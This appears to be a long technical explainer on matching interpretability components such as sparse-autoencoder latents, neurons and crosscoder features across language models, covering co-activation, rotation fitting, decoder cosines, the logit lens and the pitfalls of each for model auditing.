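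Lan and colleagues matched latents by activation, then measured how well the two sets of decoder directions lined up and compared the result with the same measure for randomly shuffled pairs. This tests the matches as a group, so a good result doesn't validate any particular pair.

When Dravid and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks, they found few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. In trained networks the number did grow, but the growth disappeared when they corrupted the alignment between the inputs. Both results suggest that the matches reflect something the models learned.

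For whole layers, an untrained baseline can overturn the conclusion that training made models alike. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar. Trained models had an average similarity of 0.612, while randomly initialised models scored higher, at 0.864.

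### Which components match

*Universal Neurons*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2024), looked for correlated neurons in small GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. Lan and colleagues applied the same idea to latents and to different models. They paired each latent with its most correlated counterpart, then removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20 per cent of pairs remained.

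The pairs that passed the filters had similar geometry. For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the decoder directions had an alignment score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Each set of directions can be transformed linearly before scoring, so the score compares the arrangement of many directions, not the effect of any one. Lan and colleagues also report that the filtering raised the scores considerably. Some sets of pairs had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an alignment score of about 0.03, so firing alike did not guarantee even this looser similarity.

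Dravid and colleagues studied how matching changes with model size in the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families. They matched neurons by Pearson correlation, kept only mutual nearest neighbours, and called these "Rosetta Neurons". In models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many neurons gave three to five times as many matches, so the share of neurons that matched fell as models grew.

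Their explanation is that matching works for neurons that mostly carry one feature. Suppose a neuron in each of two models carries the same feature, and let $s$ be the variance that comes from this feature divided by the variance from everything else mixed into the neuron. If $s$ is the same in both models and the mixtures are unrelated, the Pearson correlation between the neurons is

$$\frac{s}{1+s}$$

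An isolated feature with $s = 9$ gives a correlation of 0.9, while a crowded one with $s = 0.1$ gives 0.09. Both models may represent the crowded feature equally well but mix it with different things, so that no neuron in one model resembles any single neuron in the other. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

To explain the growth rate, Dravid and colleagues treat isolation as a limited resource. The importance $w_r$ of the $r$-th most important feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. A network with $N$ neurons divides its isolation among the features so as to maximise

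$$\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature is worth more than cleaning up one that is already clear. The solution is

$$s_r = \max\!\left(\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1,\; 0\right), \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

Features ranked beyond $r_0$ are not isolated at all. The number of features isolated well enough to match also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, slower than $N$. The measured powers correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

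The model was built to explain a power law, so producing one is not strong support for it. A better test is its prediction that matched neurons become cleaner as networks grow, while the rest remain crowded. In Pythia, the output vectors of matched neurons did line up with an increasingly narrow set of vocabulary tokens, and those of unmatched neurons did not. This is evidence about the write side, but it comes from looking at each model separately, so it doesn't show whether a neuron and its partner favour the same tokens.

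### A different text can give a different match

Suvorikova and colleagues tested how much the choice of text matters. They trained five autoencoders on one layer of TinyStories-1M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The autoencoders differed only in their random starting points. The transport cost between them was 2.57 per cent higher on stories about family than on stories about animals, and it was higher for all ten pairs of autoencoders. About 64 per cent of the difference came from changes in which latents carried the most energy, and the rest from changes in co-activation. With a fixed threshold, the text also changes the number of matches. On animal stories, 30.9 per cent of latents had a partner with a co-activation of at least 0.7, compared with 28.7 per cent on family stories.

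The overall difference did not appear in larger models. With ten starting points each, the intervals for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M all included zero. But individual matches can change even when the total stays the same. In the five-seed experiments on these models, Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether the share of weight going to particular partners differed between the topics. It differed in 55 to 73 of 120 tests, depending on the model and the width of the autoencoder.

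One match from the small model shows why a single score can be too simple. Latent 21 in one autoencoder and latent 13 in another both have "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On family stories, 98.75 per cent of latent 21's weight went to latent 13. That weight was only 54.76 per cent of latent 13's total, because latent 13's share of its dictionary's energy is about 1.8 times latent 21's share of its own. By this measure, latent 13 covers nearly everything latent 21 does, but a large part of latent 13 corresponds to other latents.

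Weak latents account for a disproportionate share of the disagreement. In the three larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues ranked latents by their energy on neutral text. The weak latents, which together held about 10 per cent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the transport cost, while the strongest latents, with half the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 per cent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found something similar when matching latents by direction instead of firing. The most frequently active latents in one autoencoder had counterparts in all eight others and the least active had none, though a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than the shared ones. A good average match may therefore be little evidence that the weak latents match, and one of them may well represent a concept that matters to an auditor.

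Small samples also make components look more distinctive than they are. After 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues labelled some latents in their shared dictionary as specific to one model. By 100,000 tokens, only 22 per cent of these still had that label, 36 per cent had turned out to be shared, and 42 per cent no longer fired often enough to classify. Of the latents first labelled as common to all four models, 92 per cent kept that label.

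### Rare inputs barely move the score

Suppose two latents fire with equal strength on 10,000 requests for medical advice, and one of them also fires, just as strongly, on 20 requests for help forging a prescription. Their co-activation is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 10{,}020}} \approx 0.999$$

An auditor might care more about those 20 requests than about all the others, but the match would still pass any practical threshold. Pearson correlation would be just as insensitive to them.

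A confidence interval can't account for such requests if the sample contains none. Suvorikova and colleagues simulated a collection in which one document in 200 belonged to a rare type with a large effect on the match. They drew 200 samples of 64 documents each, and 145 included no documents of the rare type. None of the 95 per cent confidence bands from those 145 samples contained the true values. With 4,096 documents per sample, 93.5 per cent of the bands contained them.

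It is better to collect unusual inputs deliberately and score them separately. Listing the texts on which only one component fires is also more informative than calculating the correlation to a second decimal place.

### Splitting and absorption

One dictionary may use several latents where another uses one, which is called splitting. Suppose one autoencoder has a single latent for medical requests, and another divides the same requests between a latent for adults and a latent for children. If all three have the same decoder direction, and the smaller latents fire as strongly as the single latent does on the same requests, each smaller latent's co-activation with the single latent is $\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is its share of the single latent's energy. An even split gives 0.71 for two latents and 0.58 for three. With a threshold of 0.7, the single latent therefore matches both latents in a two-way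 split but none in a three-way split, although neither split loses any information.

One-to-one matching makes this worse because it can pair the original latent with only one of the smaller latents, and must leave out the rest or pair them with something unrelated. Optimal transport can divide the original latent's weight among the smaller ones in the right proportions.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one autoencoder has a general latent for medical requests and a specific latent for children's doses, and both fire on a question about a toddler's painkiller. In the other autoencoder, the general latent doesn't fire on such questions, and a single latent adds both contributions. If children's doses make up 20 per cent of the first general latent's energy, the two general latents have a co-activation of $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89. That would pass most thresholds, but a monitor that relied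 on the second general latent would miss every question about children's doses.

In Suvorikova and colleagues' version of this example, the specific latent and the one that absorbed the general contribution have a co-activation of exactly 1. But their decoder directions differ, because one adds only the specific direction and the other adds a combination of the specific and general directions. If the two contributions were equally strong and at right angles, the decoder cosine would be 0.71. Training can encourage absorption, because a penalty on the sum of activations is smaller for one latent of strength $\sqrt{2}$ than for two of strength 1.

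If these four latents were the only ones, optimal transport with a very small $\varepsilon$ would send 20 per cent of the general latent's weight to the absorbing latent, which is exactly the share it absorbed. In a full dictionary, many other latents also take up weight, so the fractions can't be interpreted as directly.

### Latents that fire together by construction

Some methods learn one dictionary for several models and choose the active latents jointly. *SPARC* selects one set of latents per input for all its models, so a high correlation between the models' activations is partly a result of the selection rule.

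Ognev and colleagues measured this by letting each model choose its latents separately. For every latent, they took the 50 positions where it was most active in each of four models and counted the positions that all four shared. The median for *SPARC* was 34 with joint selection and 0 with separate selection. For their own method, in which one model makes the selection half of the time during training, the median fell only from 33.5 with joint selection to 31.5 with separate selection.

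The drop to 0 overstates the disagreement. With separate selection, one of the models, Gemma, used only about a quarter of the *SPARC* dictionary, so most latents could not have a four-way overlap. The joint figure also covered far fewer latents (7,054, against 28,982). But joint selection alone would not have revealed that Gemma left most of the dictionary unused.

Joint selection also favours latents that are useful to both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models. The method selects it over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model, because its total benefit is 1.2. A count of shared latents will be too high if the method has left out latents that help only one model. Separate selection removes the forced co-firing, though training may still have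 rewarded the models for agreeing.

### Reusing a description

If two components have a sound read-side match, a description of when one fires can be reused for the other. Ognev and colleagues tested this on latents whose descriptions worked well in at least one model. Across all four models, these descriptions scored an average of 0.85 at identifying the latent, where 1 is best. Only 17 per cent of latents had a description good enough to include, so the result applies to latents that are easy to describe.

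Dravid and colleagues found that a matched neuron can also be a precise detector. They used one neuron from Pythia-6.9B, matched to a neuron in OPT, to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. The neuron's F1 score, which combines the share of JavaScript functions it found with the share of its selections that were JavaScript, was 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that neurons with clearly defined triggers are the ones that match.

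If a latent in another model strongly matched latent A from the earlier example, the match would justify reusing the description "fires at the end of requests for medical advice", at least for the kinds of request tested, but not "pushes the model towards refusal".

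## Compare the directions they write

The quickest way to compare what two latents do is to compute the cosine between their decoder directions, since one matrix multiplication scores every pair. Chance matches are also less of a problem than they are with correlations. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Even the highest cosine between a given direction and 16,384 random ones would be only about 0.15, well below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

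A high cosine similarity between the directions two latents write means that they add nearly the same vector, provided both directions use the same coordinates. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of one model share coordinates exactly, a model and its fine-tuned version usually share them roughly, and two independently trained models do not share them. Even with shared coordinates, nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if later layers respond only to the difference between them.

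### The same function in rotated coordinates

Suppose a small model's residual stream has two coordinates. Latent A adds the direction (1, 0), and the unembedding vector for "Sorry" is (0.5, 0.25). We can build a second model by applying a 90-degree rotation, which turns $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$, to every vector that the first model writes to the stream or reads from it.

| | First model | Second model |
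|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Unembedding vector for "Sorry" | (0.5, 0.25) | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| Change in the "Sorry" logit per unit of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rotation doesn't change the dot product between any written vector and any read vector, so the two models give the same output for every input. But the cosine between the two versions of latent A is 0, and it would be −1 if the rotation were 180 degrees.

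A real transformer has the same freedom, provided that its normalisation depends only on the length of the residual stream vector and any scaling of individual coordinates is moved into the neighbouring weights. The training loss then doesn't depend on which rotated set of axes the model uses. MLP neurons are different because the activation function acts on each one separately, so reordering them leaves the model unchanged but mixing them does not. A neuron's output vector still lies in the residual stream, so comparing output vectors between independently trained models has the same problem.

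### Fitting a rotation

If both models process the same tokens, their activations can reveal the rotation. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ hold the activations of the two models, with one row per token and the average row subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix $R$ that brings the second set closest to the first without stretching it:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|H_2 R - H_1\|_F^2$$

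The double bars with an $F$ stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The singular value decomposition $H_2^\top H_1 = U \Sigma V^\top$ gives the solution $R = UV^\top$, which may include a reflection. The comparison between latent $j$ of the first model and latent $k$ of the second then becomes $d_j \cdot R^\top d_k$. In the two-coordinate example, the fitted $R$ turns (0, 1) back into (1, 0), and the cosine rises from 0 to 1.

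McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this method on models that share an architecture but started from different random weights. The smaller ones have two layers and 104,448 parameters, and learned to track nested brackets. In one group of five, four models used the first model's trained input and output weights, frozen, which ties the models' coordinates together at the input and output. A second group of five shared no weights, and neither did nine language models from the Pythia-70m family. Shared weights therefore can't explain the results for the second group or the Pythia models, but those results apply only to models of the same architecture and width.

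An autoencoder trained on the first Pythia model reconstructed the other models' activations badly. From the third layer onwards, it was less accurate than always guessing the average activation. After rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. For the small models with no shared weights, the figure was 97 to 99 per cent. The Pythia rotations were about as far from the identity matrix as random rotations would be, with an average distance of 31.99 against an expected 32.00.

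Good reconstruction is a weak test of whether individual latents match. On the bracket task, McCann's autoencoder also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Comparing when the latents fire is a stricter test. McCann applied one autoencoder to two Pythia models and computed the Pearson correlation between each latent's activations on the same text. The average correlation ranged across layers from 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and from 0.25 to 0.44 after. Rotation recovers a good deal of what the models share, but many latents still fire differently.

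One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. In separately trained autoencoders for the Pythia models, matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at the middle layers, before any rotation was applied. If the axes were random, the best matches among about 4,000 latents should reach only about 0.16. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, but a rotation should turn the decoder directions as well. The decoders may agree because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, since training used a pool of only 65,536 tokens per model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* raises a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection whose autoencoders all started from one random seed.

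McCann also took three steering directions from one Pythia model and added them to the other models without rotating them. They changed the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as they had in the original model. This measures how far the probabilities moved but not which way, so the experiment can't show whether rotating the directions would have restored their intended effects.

A fitted rotation needs its own control because in 512 dimensions it has 130,816 adjustable numbers, enough to fit accidental patterns in a small sample. It is safer to fit the rotation on some texts and test it on others, and to repeat the process with one model's texts shuffled.

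The axes also move during a single model's training. In McCann's test on a Pythia model, an autoencoder from step 3,000 failed at step 143,000, with an explained variance of −0.86, which rotation raised to 0.73. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and is usually much shorter. McCann cites a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which autoencoders transferred between base and chat models with only light retraining. An auditor can check the axes by fitting a rotation between the two versions. A rotation close to the identity (distance near 0) supports comparing directions as they are. A distance near $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the width of the stream, is typical of unrelated models.

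### The right direction at the wrong time

Even in shared coordinates, two latents with matching decoder directions may fire on different inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared two autoencoders trained on the same MLP of Pythia-160M that differed only in their initial weights. It matched their latents once by decoder weights and once by encoder weights. The decoder and encoder cosines were strongly correlated, and when the two matchings gave a latent different partners, both cosines were usually low. In total, 42 per cent of latents had the same partner in both matchings, with both cosines at least 0.7. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

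So a close decoder match often comes with a close encoder match. But this depends on how the dictionary chooses its active latents, as Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found when they compared seven methods on two vision models and two language models. They trained each dictionary from three starting points, matched latents by decoder cosine, and then measured the Pearson correlation between the activations of each pair. These are the averages for five of the methods:

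| Method | Decoder cosine | Pearson correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TopK (keeps the k largest activations) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ConSDL (the paper's own) | 0.84 | 0.78 |

MP-SAE would be nearly as consistent as ConSDL if judged by decoder cosine alone. MP-SAE picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, so a different early choice can probably change all the later ones. Poor pairing doesn't explain its low correlation. When Choi and colleagues instead matched latents by the images that activated them, on one vision model, the correlation rose only from 0.276 to 0.288.

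Choi and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, where the true directions and activations are known, show that an encoder can compute inaccurate activations even when the directions are nearly correct. A ReLU autoencoder with 3,072 latents learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 to the true ones, but its activations had a correlation of 0.833 with the true activations. When they kept the directions and replaced the encoder with a separate calculation of the best activations for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975.

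Redundant latents can also inflate the average decoder cosine, because a direction that appears many times in both dictionaries is easy to match. In a version of ConSDL trained without a penalty on redundancy, removing near-duplicates lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.78 on a vision model and from 0.84 to 0.79 on Pythia-160M.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also tests what matched latents do. Its audit uses a toy model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and learns to represent 22 of them. For each of the 22, the audit finds the latent with the closest decoder direction and removes it while only that feature is present. "Ablation specificity" is the drop in the feature's output divided by the average change in the others. In a good dictionary the median was 168.8, so removing a matched latent usually affected its own feature far more than the others. In a deliberately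 poor dictionary the median was 0, because 17 of the 22 latents never fired for the feature they matched.

One of those 17 had a cosine of 0.92, above the audit's threshold of 0.9 for a match. Most of the others would have failed that threshold, since dictionaries trained with the same settings recovered only about 11 per cent of features at that level. Across both dictionaries, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657. When the audit retrained the dictionaries and included only latents that fired, the correlation was 0.859 for the good dictionary and 0.471 for the poor one. A decoder cosine is more informative about effects when the dictionary is good, though these figures come from about 20 latents each.

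Even with better training, the retrained good dictionary still had two latents that never fired for their matched features, despite cosines above 0.999. The toy model had stored some features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. The dictionary had only one latent for each such pair, and it fired only for the feature with which it had a positive cosine. The audit ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the latent as a match for both features.

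The same choice caused an error in the steering test. An early version of the code always pushed a latent in the positive direction, even when its match was negative, and measured no effect because the model's output can't fall below zero. With the sign corrected, steering one of the two silent latents in the negative direction raised its feature's output with a specificity of 310. So a latent that is useless for detecting a feature can still steer it. Comparisons of directions should always keep the sign.

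### Directions drift between layers

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that a concept's direction often changes from one layer to the next, even though all layers add to the same residual stream. They trained one crosscoder on every layer of an 18-layer model. Each latent had a single activation but a separate decoder direction for each layer, so the researchers could follow its direction through the model. Most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent's contribution remained large.

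In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues compared the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. For latents present in both, the two directions were positively correlated on average, but only weakly and with much variation. The researchers suggest that MLPs pass on many features with the same meaning but in a different direction. These results are preliminary, and using a crosscoder means assuming that a latent which fires on the same texts is the same feature in every layer. Still, the results give a reason to expect low cosines between layers even when the information persists.

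Researchers nevertheless use decoder cosine to trace features through a model. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compared each residual-stream latent in Gemma 2 2B with latents from the previous layer and from the MLP and attention outputs of its own layer. A feature whose closest match was in the previous layer had probably carried over, and one with a close match only in the MLP output had probably been created by the MLP. Removing the closest earlier latent was much more likely to switch off the later one than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. The latents came from Gemma Scope, where the common random seed may have raised the cosines, but that alone wouldn't explain the effect of removing a latent.

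Searching for high cosines may find real connections but miss most of them. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for target latents in layer 8 of Pythia-160M that depended on both a latent in layer 7 and a latent in the layer-8 MLP output. They tested 262,735 triples of latents by removing the MLP latent's contribution wherever it and the layer-7 latent were both active. In 38,125 triples, this changed the target latent by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0 per cent of those, neither of the two earlier latents had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1 per cent of them.

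When the MLP latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2 per cent of triples showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5 per cent overall. A high cosine was therefore useful evidence of a connection in this test, but a low one didn't rule it out. The gap was smaller in Gemma-3-4B, where 53.6 per cent of strong triples fell below 0.7 on both cosines. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples in that model. In both models they removed only the MLP latent, so the main test doesn't show that the layer-7 latent was necessary.

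Part of the explanation is that decoder cosine compares two write directions, while one latent influences another through what the second one reads. Let $w_t$ be the encoder vector of the target latent $t$, and let the MLP latent $u$ contribute $z_u d_u$. Removing that contribution changes the target's input, before its activation function, by

$$-z_u\,(w_t \cdot d_u)$$

This expression doesn't include the target's decoder direction, so the decoder cosine $d_t \cdot d_u$ is a good substitute only to the extent that the target's encoder and decoder vectors point the same way. Everything else in the stream also affects whether the change is enough to switch the target on or off.

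### Different latents for the same subspace

A low cosine can also mean that two dictionaries have divided the same information differently. Suppose a group of related features occupies four dimensions. One dictionary uses the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another uses (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, but every cosine between them is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7.

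Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7, changing only the random starting point, and counted how often each latent had a counterpart in the other runs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The main directions they spanned together were closely similar from run to run, even though the individual latents didn't match.

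A synthetic test showed how this can happen. It used 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, removing a group of unstable latents harmed next-token predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

A researcher can test for a shared subspace by measuring how much of a latent's direction lies in the space spanned by a group of latents from the other dictionary. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space, the score is $\|Q^\top d_j\|$. In the four-dimensional example it is 1 for every latent. The baseline is the score of a random direction, which is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a $k$-dimensional space in $d$ dimensions, or 0.07 for 4 dimensions out of 768. But the unstable latents of Gerasimov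 and colleagues had an effective dimension of 59 to 65 per cent of the full width, and a random direction would score about 0.8 on a space of that size. Agreement between subspaces is therefore most convincing when they are small, and even then it supports a claim about the group rather than about any single latent.

### Reading a direction as words

Another way to compare directions is to translate them into tokens. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the model stopped at that layer. It was designed to read the model's intermediate predictions, but it also works on a decoder direction. Each token $t$ gets the score $u_t \cdot d_j$, and the latent directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. The lens would distinguish the invented medical latents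 A and B, whose dashboards were identical.

The lens avoids the problem of arbitrary axes because its scores belong to tokens. In the two-coordinate example, "Sorry" scores 0.5 in both models even though the directions are at right angles. If two models have the same vocabulary, a researcher can subtract the mean from each list of scores and compare the full lists without fitting a rotation. The full lists are better evidence than the top ten tokens, which may agree while thousands of others differ. The sizes of the scores are harder to compare because the final normalisation divides by the size of the stream, which may differ between models. If that normalisation also scales individual coordinates, the researcher must include the scaling in the unembedding matrix, or the ranking of tokens may be wrong.

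The main limitation is that the lens leaves out every later layer. It uses the unembedding matrix in place of the Jacobian $J$ from the earlier formula, which is reasonable near the end of the model but often not near the beginning. If later layers move a concept to another axis, as the drift results suggest, its direction in an early layer may produce a list of unrelated tokens. A meaningless list is not evidence that a latent does nothing, because the latent may affect the output by changing which positions attention heads attend to, as Liu and Deng described.

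A clear list can also mislead, because the lens leaves out how later layers respond. Suppose latent A directly raises the "Sorry" logit by 2, but a later MLP responds to A by adding a vector that lowers it by 3. Under the lens, A would appear to promote refusal, but removing A would raise the "Sorry" logit by 1. An average Jacobian like Murphy and Brostow's would include the later layers' typical response, but measuring the effect on a particular prompt requires running the model with A removed.

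## Read a crosscoder's "shared" and "exclusive" labels

A crosscoder matches features across two models by learning a single dictionary for both. Each latent has one activation and two decoder directions, one per model. Researchers call a latent "shared" if both directions are substantial and "exclusive" if only one is. Both labels can mislead, because a shared latent may add opposite vectors in the two models, and an exclusive latent may stand for something that both models represent.

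### One activation for both models

Take a base model and the chat model that developers made from it. In the design of Lindsey and colleagues, the activation of latent $j$ on text $x$ is

$$z_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_j^{\text{base}} \cdot a^{\text{base}}(x) + w_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot a^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

where $a^{\text{base}}$ and $a^{\text{chat}}$ are the two models' activations at the same layer, and the $w$ are encoder vectors. The crosscoder then approximates each model's activation with that model's own decoder directions:

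$$\hat a^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat a^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Training minimises the two squared errors plus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|a^{\text{base}} - \hat a^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|a^{\text{chat}} - \hat a^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)\Big]$$

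The directions no longer have length 1, because their lengths now record how much the latent contributes to each model.

Exclusive latents exist because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. If a latent is useful only for the chat model, the penalty pulls its base direction towards zero with the same force however short that direction gets. A penalty on the combined length, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, would pull less as the base direction shrank. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the combined penalty doesn't produce exclusive latents.

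A crosscoder multiplies both directions of a latent by the same number $z_j(x)$, so the latent's two halves have a co-activation of exactly 1 for any two models. This value is therefore not evidence about the models, as a co-activation near 1 would be if the two autoencoders had been trained separately.

A latent may also fire mostly because of one model's activation. Suppose that on some request for medical advice the chat term in the encoder is 5, the base term is −1 and $b_j$ is 0. The latent fires with strength 4, and the crosscoder adds $4d_j^{\text{base}}$ to its reconstruction of the base model's activation, even though that activation lowered the score. If the base activation contains no such contribution, adding it increases the base reconstruction error, so training discourages it. It may still happen if the chat reconstruction improves by more. Subtracting $4d_j^{\text{base}}$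 from the base model's activation would then remove a contribution that the activation never contained.

A researcher can record the two encoder terms separately to see which model drives a latent. A lopsided result is only a hint, because the two activations often carry nearly the same information, and training may then put most of the encoder weight on one of them for no important reason. A more direct test is to check whether the base model's activation moves along $d_j^{\text{base}}$ when the latent fires.

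In the linear case, the causal similarity between two models was the co-activation times $\cos(J_A d_j, J_B d_k)$. A crosscoder fixes the co-activation at 1, so the similarity equals the cosine, which the crosscoder doesn't measure.

### "Shared" means similar length

The usual score is the relative decoder norm, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* defines as

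$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

The score is 0 if only the base direction has any length, 1 if only the chat direction does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. The paper calls a latent base-only if its score is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. This means the shorter direction is at least 80 per cent as long as the longer one in a shared latent, and at most 20 per cent as long in an exclusive latent.

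Other papers use other formulas. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides one length by the sum of both. For lengths of 1 and 0.2, the first formula gives 0.9 and this one 0.83, so a cut-off from one paper can't be used in another without checking. The scores also depend on the scale of the activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the chat model's activations are larger overall, which shifts the scores of all the shared latents towards the chat side.

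Neither formula contains the angle between the two directions. If $d_j^{\text{base}} = (1, 0)$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}} = (-1, 0)$, the relative norm is 0.5, the most "shared" value possible, even though the latent adds opposite vectors in the two models. Computing the decoder cosine as well would show that the directions are opposite.

### Shared latents that point in different directions

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and of its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model. Almost all of the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, which Lindsey and colleagues took to suggest that these latents represent the same concept and perform the same function in both. But for a few thousand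 shared latents, the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate in depth.

These few thousand latents, out of a million, are about as many as the exclusive latents in either model. An auditor who looks only at the exclusive ones would miss this second group of candidates.

In Gemma 2 2B, as in Claude, most shared latents have aligned directions and some have very low or negative cosines. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* uses two crosscoders trained on the base and chat versions of this model, each with 73,728 latents. The L1 crosscoder was trained with the penalty given above. The BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on length. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $z_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$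 and sets the rest to zero. In the L1 crosscoder, 90 per cent of the 53,569 shared latents had a cosine above 0.9. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61 per cent of 62,373 did, which leaves about 24,000 shared latents whose base and chat directions are about 26 degrees or more apart. Most of the paper is about chat-only latents, and it describes the shared ones as "relatively unexplored".

A simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gives some support to the idea of an old concept in a new use. They generated artificial activations for two imaginary models that had most of their factors in common. When they rotated the common factors further in one model, the crosscoder's shared latents had lower cosines, which they read as "same features, used differently". The simulation shows that rotation can produce low cosines, but not that it is the usual cause. It also has no later layers. In a real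 model, those layers could change along with the directions and leave the effects the same.

Another possible cause is the crosscoder itself. Suppose the base model has one concept and the chat model has a different one, and both are active on exactly the same tokens. The crosscoder can represent them with two exclusive latents, or it can merge them into one latent with unrelated directions, which would then represent two concepts rather than one concept with a new use. Both options give equally good reconstruction and the same L1 penalty, since the penalty only adds up the directions' lengths. But BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, and the merged version uses one instead of two. BatchTopK therefore favors merging any two latents that fire together, whatever their directions. This may partly explain why the share of well-aligned latents was so much lower in the BatchTopK crosscoder,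 though that comparison wasn't designed to test this explanation.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also noticed that the low-cosine latents in real models tend to fire in specific contexts, often on a single token. Merging is a plausible explanation, because two models may do quite different things with the same word at the same moment. A real change in how the chat model handles that word is also plausible.

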